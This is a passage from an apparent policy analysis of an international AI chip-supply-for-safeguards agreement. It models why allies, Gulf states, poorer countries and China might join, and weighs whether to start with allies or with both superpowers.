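The states that make chips and chipmaking machines also care about what they can sell, which the condition doesn't capture. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands account for about 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment. American Compass reports that 70 percent of the Dutch company ASML's 2024 sales of deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before its most advanced, went to China. A club that excluded China would put those sales at risk, while an agreement that included China might protect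 some of them.

American Compass proposes that Washington press reluctant allies with a rule that lets it restrict foreign products made with American technology. Washington would give them time to impose their own controls first and offer rewards, such as help securing critical minerals. This pressure could work for export controls, where the United States has used it before, but it would be a poor way to win support for training safeguards, which only work if a government's own inspectors take them seriously. Europe offers some willingness to build on, since the EU signed the call for human control of AI that the United States declined to sign.

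Gulf states may be harder to recruit than their wealth and lack of domestic AI chips suggest, because the Emirates and Saudi Arabia can already buy large numbers of chips in return for investment and security assurances. If a Gulf state valued getting all the chips it wanted at 100, and existing deals gave it 90 percent of them, the agreement could add at most 10. If the drawbacks of joining amounted to 50, it would join only if the United States made future sales depend on safeguards. It could then fairly complain that the terms had changed after it invested.

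The promised supply is also less certain than it was. On 20 November Trump said "we're not going to allow our companies to build" data centers abroad. If he meant this literally, it would undercut American companies' plans in the Gulf. Abu Dhabi might therefore value a written guarantee of delivery, which a safeguards agreement could offer, more than a larger allowance.

Around the time of the November rule, Singapore and Malaysia offered help only with diversion, the problem Washington had raised. Their offers suggest that buyers respond to the conditions a supplier sets, but do not show how the two governments would react to a limit on training.

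For most poorer countries L is close to zero, because nobody there is about to attempt a frontier training run. V may also be small if the country lacks the electricity to run many chips. Suppose V = 10, c = 5 and L = 0, with no domestic chips and no gain in safety. The country joins if it thinks suppliers are more likely than not to keep their word (q above 0.5). If richer members paid four-fifths of its costs, it would join at any q above 0.1. MIRI expects small countries to hesitate mainly over the expense of monitoring states outside the agreement, which is large relative to their economies and highest at first, when there are more outsiders to watch and fewer members to share the work.

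The main alternative for other states would be Chinese technology. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, warned in 2025 that China was exporting Huawei chips and DeepSeek's models to the Global South. AI Frontiers replied that Huawei wasn't exporting AI chips and probably wouldn't until it had met demand at home. But anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a country that mainly wants a good model in its own language may not need many of the agreement's chips.

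### Allies first, or both powers from the start

The coalition of allies that O'Keefe proposes could start without China's agreement, and its members could test inspection methods on one another before trying them on a rival. MIRI thinks a halt has to include the United States and China early, along with suppliers such as Taiwan and the Netherlands.

Starting with allies gives China time to make more of its own chips, which would make it harder to persuade to join. With the numbers used at the start and R = 0, China would need q above 0.71 if it supplied 30 percent of its own chips and above 0.83 if it supplied 40 percent. At 50 percent, access to chips alone could no longer persuade it. Refusing China chips in the meantime would also give it a stronger reason to reach that level. Members would be at a disadvantage too, because each would be limiting its own developers while Chinese ones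 carried on. MIRI expects affected companies to lobby against joining, and thinks the reluctance could spread from one country to the next. An allied club would probably respond by keeping its training rules loose, which would make it easier to form but less effective against the largest risks.

An agreement that began with both powers would raise R and lower L for each of them. Coe and Vaynman's account of the superpowers behind the NPT gives some historical support for starting with them. Chips could also reduce how much China would need to trust the United States. In the table for the two powers, each had to be more than 82 percent sure that the other would keep its limits. Suppose that China supplies 30 percent of its own chip needs, trusts the promise of supply at q = 0.5, and would receive the chips whether or not the United States kept its limits. The chips are then worth 35 to China.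 Mutual restraint would leave it 45 better off instead of 10, and being deceived would leave it 10 worse off instead of 45. China would need to be only about 18 percent sure that the United States would keep its limits. If China supplied 60 percent of its needs, the figure would be 45 percent.

In such an agreement, chips would partly insure China against American cheating but would not reassure the United States, which would still need its 82 percent and would have helped its rival in the meantime. That is a reason to deliver the chips gradually, as inspectors report good results, although slow delivery also makes them worth less as insurance.

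Starting with both China and the United States would be hard because the inspection tools aren't ready and the presidents' one shared commitment on military AI is known only from Bessent's description. An agreement that waited for both governments to be willing at the same time might never start. Allies could begin registering chips and testing inspections now without China's signature, and leave binding limits on training until China accepted them too.

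O'Keefe leaves open whether China could ever join Chips for Peace. That avoids an argument among the founding members, but it gives Chinese officials no offer to compare with the cost of building their own chip factories. The founding members would do better to publish at the outset the terms on which China could join, including how many chips it would receive in return for which inspections. Otherwise Beijing would have good reason to treat the club as a form of export control.
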